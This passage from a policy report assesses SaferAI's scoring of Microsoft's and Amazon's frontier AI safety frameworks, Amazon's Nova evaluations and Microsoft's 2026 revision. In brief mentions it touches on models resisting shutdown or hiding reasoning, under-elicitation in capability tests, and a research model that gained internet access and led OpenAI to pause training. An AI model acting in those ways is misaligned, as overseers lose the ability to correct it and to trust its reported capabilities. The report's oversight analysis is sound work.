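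SaferAI marks Microsoft down for its vague trigger, and Amazon for promising only to hold back deployment without clearly addressing use inside the company. The two clauses get the same score, which is odd because only Microsoft's covers development. The gap between Microsoft and xAI is harder to defend, because it doesn't fit the study's own rule that firm promises should score higher than discretionary ones. SaferAI gives xAI 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", a commitment SaferAI itself calls heavily hedged, and gives Microsoft half that for writing that it "will" pause.

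The halt clause makes up about 3% of the total, so raising Microsoft's score on it from 25% to 50% would add 0.8 points to its overall result. Readers who consider the promise to stop the most important part of a framework will therefore learn more from comparing the clauses directly than from the totals.

### How reliable are the scores?

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently, and several of their own scoring decisions are debatable. They give Anthropic and OpenAI 50% for their descriptions of capability thresholds, noting that both use graded levels. Microsoft has graded levels too but gets 25% because they find words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" too vague, although Anthropic's weapons threshold also uses "significantly". If Microsoft got 50% for both its threshold descriptions and its halt clause, its total would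 rise to just over 19%.

SaferAI may have scored Amazon leniently on external audit. It gave Amazon 50% for hiring outside specialists to attack its models, which is useful testing but not an audit of whether Amazon follows its framework.

SaferAI's assessment also contains mistakes. It says Amazon leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, but Amazon's framework names both, and SaferAI lists them in the same entry. The error may not have changed the score, since Microsoft covers similar risks and also gets 25%. SaferAI also praises Google DeepMind for naming three safety councils, after noting that Google DeepMind had removed those names from its latest version. Some outdated scores remain. One table gives Microsoft 75% for internal audit, instead of 50%, and 19% overall.

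The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. This doesn't directly affect the scores of the other five companies, but it suggests that a company can do well by writing a framework with SaferAI's criteria in mind. The researchers also suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

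SaferAI's researchers check whether a framework contains a commitment, but don't judge whether the commitment is good. A company can therefore score well by describing a threshold precisely, even if the threshold is too high to prevent harm. Stein-Perlman called Amazon's thresholds "high and vague", but SaferAI's method tests only for vagueness.

These problems make the two-point gap with Google DeepMind almost meaningless, but they are much too small to explain the gap of about 15 points with Anthropic and OpenAI, which is spread across all four groups.

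### Flexible thresholds or firm commitments?

Many of the low scores stem from a disagreement about how much a company should commit to in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* makes Microsoft's case for flexible, qualitative thresholds more fully. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all five companies. It points out that nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from records of how often components have failed. AI developers mostly lack comparable records, so their estimates tend to be qualitative, and any numbers they have are often expert guesses.

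SaferAI replies that a numerical threshold can be flexible. It wants Microsoft to publish the tests and cut-offs it currently uses, then improve them as the science develops. Until then, it argues, a cautious number may be less arbitrary than a qualitative description and could help outsiders better predict what the company will do.

SaferAI has the better argument, partly because Microsoft's framework already uses a provisional number, 10^26 operations, as its computing trigger. Microsoft also reconsiders the framework every six months, so a bad cut-off wouldn't have to last long. Amazon could likewise state how large a difference in an uplift study would count as "material". Companies might treat a result just below the cut-off as proof of safety, but they can make the same mistake with a qualitative threshold, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

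No company, including the leading labs, scores above 10% for setting a measurable target for its deployment measures, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Google DeepMind has become less specific. In the second version of its framework, it said that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough. In the third, it said that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also removed an example of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to reach a threshold. These changes might reflect what Google DeepMind has learned, but SaferAI found no clear explanation for them.

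Companies also disagree about what to compare a model's risk with. The Frontier Model Forum says a company can use a fixed baseline, which may put it at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful, or count only the risk its model adds to what is already available, which may let overall risk rise gradually. Microsoft partly takes the second approach, and so does Amazon, whose thresholds for weapons and hacking count only help beyond what is publicly available. SaferAI objects to this approach in Microsoft's framework but not in Amazon's. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic went further and said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

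Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility makes sense if a framework is mainly a way for a company to develop its own methods. Flexibility is a bigger problem if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to its commitments. Microsoft and Amazon accepted that purpose in Seoul, when they agreed that it should be possible to assess breaches. The problem matters more under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and a promise to act "as appropriate" would be hard to enforce.

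## What have the companies done since, and does it answer the criticism?

Since February 2025, Amazon has published two detailed evaluations of its own models but seems to have left its framework unchanged. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, but results from the tests it promised are harder to find.

### Amazon's evaluations of its Nova models

In July 2025, Amazon staff concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) that Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, was safe to release. In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about a newer reasoning model. Nemesys Insights reviewed the weapons results, and METR reviewed the AI research results. Neither report names an outside reviewer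 for the hacking results.

| Domain | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, benchmarks | Hazardous biology 84%, hazardous chemistry 66%, correcting laboratory procedures 48% | 82%, 71% and 49% on the same tests; 29% on expert virology |
| CBRN, human testing | Experts graded answers to 120 biology prompts | Study with nearly 800 participants |
| Hacking, 40 benchmark challenges | 2.5% solved unaided, 7.5% with guidance | 10% unaided, 15% with guidance |
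| Hacking, human testing | Amazon's security teams tried to make malware and find unknown flaws | Testers used the model against simulated company networks |
| AI research | Machine-learning tasks and 100 multi-agent simulations | Machine-learning tasks |
| Amazon's conclusion | Below all three thresholds | Below all three thresholds |

Premier's weapons result was less reassuring than the conclusion suggests. The model refused 17% of Nemesys's prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. The test did not compare people with and without the model, so it was not an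 uplift study.

The study of Nova 2.0 Lite was much larger. Nemesys judged the model to be below the "overall" CBRN threshold, but found that it gave people meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. It deserves credit for acting on the finding and publishing it, but it doesn't say how large the effect was. Krishna and colleagues report that the model was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but give no separate verdict for radiological ones. Amazon's threshold covers any CBRN weapon, so an overall verdict doesn't establish that the model was below it for radiological weapons. Help with planning an attack may fall far short of enabling a non-expert to reliably build and use a weapon, but outsiders can't check how far short.

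The virology score also needed more explanation. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the test, while expert virologists average 22%, even with internet access. The test covers troubleshooting laboratory work, which is not the same as making a weapon, but Amazon's threshold refers to "expert-level, interactive instruction" and the report doesn't discuss how the score relates to that threshold.

The hacking tests on Premier had a different problem. In one challenge, content filters blocked the model before it could produce a working exploit. That is a good sign for the filters, but it means the challenge wasn't the "maximal capability evaluation" Amazon had promised. Krishna and colleagues also attribute some of Premier's failures to its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge, which would mean the tests understated its abilities.

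METR noticed that filters were also running during the AI research simulations and recommended repeating some tests without them. It still agreed that Premier was below the threshold, after finding that the model's solutions to six research tasks either didn't work or were clearly worse than the reference solutions. It reached the same conclusion about Nova 2.0 Lite, relying mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon. This time Amazon also gave METR information that helped it "rule out severe under-elicitation" and estimate the longest possible delay between the model's internal use and its public release. Internal use was one of the subjects Stein-Perlman had found missing from Amazon's framework.

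None of this makes "material uplift" measurable. Amazon doesn't say what benchmark score, or what difference between two groups of people, would cross a threshold. It gives its results to specialists, who decide whether the model is below the threshold. Amazon therefore still hasn't met SaferAI's request for published cut-offs. The complaint that Amazon's tests are vague is much weaker now, though, because Amazon names its benchmarks, gives most of its scores and publishes outside opinions that include some criticism.

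Amazon's models may also have passed because they were not very capable. In June 2026 Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, said that the models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began retiring most of the Nova family, including Premier, the next month to concentrate on one frontier model.

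On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced a model called Ergo. It scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 71.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but was far behind on scientific tasks. Ergo is a harder test of Amazon's framework because Amazon released the model's weights, so anyone can run it without the filters and monitoring that Amazon strengthened after the radiological finding. Much more therefore depends on whether the capability tests were right, and the framework commits Amazon to publishing information about them with the launch.

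### Has Amazon revised its framework?

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least annually and update it "as necessary". Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (October 2025) still relied on the February text, as did the January 2026 evaluation. No revised version seems to have appeared since. Amazon may have reviewed the text and decided to keep it, which its promise allows.

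California's SB 53 could require more. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, companies with annual revenues above $500 million that pass a computing threshold must publish a framework, and a transparency report for each model they release. The National Law Review adds that they must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but the law covers it only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't always have to publish them. Amazon could therefore have a newer framework that the public hasn't seen.

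Recent statements by Amazon's executives don't suggest that a broader halt clause is coming. In September 2026 the company called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Two months later Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, *Get the foundation right*, 2026).

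### Microsoft's February 2026 revision

Microsoft says it revised its framework after the completion of the EU code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI. It seems to have written the new version at least partly to comply with them.

| Clause | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation |
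| Capability thresholds | Four levels for each capability | Same levels for the original three, none for the new two |
| Models screened | Any built for, or expected to have, frontier capabilities, and any above 10^26 operations | Any covered by frontier AI laws, and heavily fine-tuned models |
| Repeat of the closer examination | At least every six months | Only after material changes to a deployed model's risks |
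| Halt clause | Pause development and deployment if Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | Same wording |
| Audit | Internal | Internal |
| Safeguards at high and critical levels | "Further review and mitigations" | Same wording |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months, with material changes public within 30 days |

The revision answers some of SaferAI's criticisms. Microsoft now says it models each risk by working through specific scenarios, attackers and technical obstacles, although it doesn't publish the results. It describes how it looks for new dangers and has added a process for investigating serious incidents and reporting them to regulators. Experts independent of a model's developers now decide whether to involve outside evaluators, and Microsoft will disclose their role "where applicable".

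Adding loss of control is a limited step, because Microsoft has no thresholds for it yet and says it is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Microsoft has also deleted the half-sentence about monitoring a model's written-out reasoning, which was the closest thing the first version had to an assurance process.

Several other criticisms still apply. Microsoft hasn't clarified "meaningful uplift", put a number on its risk tolerance, or said how well its safeguards must work. It has also weakened a commitment that SaferAI had given it credit for. It now promises to repeat only the initial screening every six months, not the closer examination.

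In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which forbids the company's own models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). This begins to address Stein-Perlman's complaint that Microsoft had nothing on alignment. But a rule against resisting shutdown is only useful if Microsoft can tell whether a model would follow it, and its framework has no settled test for that.

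### Would Microsoft's triggers catch its own models?

On its own, Microsoft's original computing trigger would now miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 training operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Microsoft's other trigger, for models that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", would have covered a similar model of its own.

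Microsoft has since replaced both triggers with the criteria set by law. This lowers the computing threshold for models it offers in Europe, because EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The EU also counts all training, whereas Microsoft's old trigger counted only pre-training. Microsoft would now screen a model offered in Europe and trained with 5 × 10^25 operations even if it did not expect the model to be unusually capable.

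The new version could still miss an efficient model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an in-house reasoning model that uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. LabIndex's *MAI-Thinking-1* puts its training data at 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb multiplies active parameters by tokens and then by six:

6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

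That is about a sixteenth of Microsoft's old compute trigger. It is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25, which later training would reach only by adding more than half as much compute again. The old capability-based trigger would probably have covered MAI-Thinking-1, which LabIndex calls Microsoft's first in-house frontier reasoning model. The new rules might not cover it unless European regulators designated it for another reason, which they can do. Microsoft may have screened the model anyway, but dropping the capability-based trigger was a mistake because, although it depended on Microsoft's judgement, it didn't go out of date when training became more efficient.

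Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a stand-alone report comparable to Amazon's two. Its framework puts evaluation summaries in each model's documentation, so outsiders have to look for them model by model. A cyber rating would be especially useful for MAI Cyber 2 Flash, one of the models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Microsoft markets it for defence and says it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Skill at finding flaws can also help attackers, and the "high" level for hacking in Microsoft's framework includes helping people with modest skills exploit newly discovered flaws.

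AI models now seem closer to Microsoft's threshold for AI research than to Amazon's. Amazon says Ergo can carry out long, multi-step tasks by itself. That puts Microsoft's high level for autonomy (several days' worth of human work, or most expert coding) much closer than it seemed in early 2025. Amazon's threshold, the full replacement of human researchers, is still far beyond such a model. The same system could therefore require extra safeguards under Microsoft's framework but not under Amazon's.

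### Why did both companies do better on the White House commitments?

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises from 2023. Microsoft and Amazon each scored at least 60%, above the average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. SaferAI gave the two companies' frameworks, Microsoft's and Amazon's, only 18%.

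These results are compatible. The companies' promises to the White House included labelling AI-generated content, rewarding people who report security flaws, and funding research on social problems. Large technology companies often do these things already, and none of them makes a capability threshold clearer. SaferAI gave no credit for work outside a company's framework.

Conduct scores also depend on which conduct the reviewers count. AI Lab Watch looked mainly at extreme risks and gave Microsoft 3%. Amazon's Nova reports would improve the company's record on conduct but would not raise its framework's score under SaferAI's method. The White House study could credit only what companies disclosed, so the average score of 17% for protecting model weights may partly reflect secrecy about security rather than poor security.

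### How have Anthropic and OpenAI changed their policies?

Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, while Microsoft kept its halt clause word for word, so Microsoft's written promise to pause is now firmer than Anthropic's. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse changes in that policy. The institute still credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, which Microsoft and Amazon lack. It found that the leading companies' updated frameworks in general "have weak teeth".

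OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers systemic risks such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) also described new requirements for safety cases and for two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. The first review covers internal use, which Amazon's halt clause doesn't clearly reach. OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.
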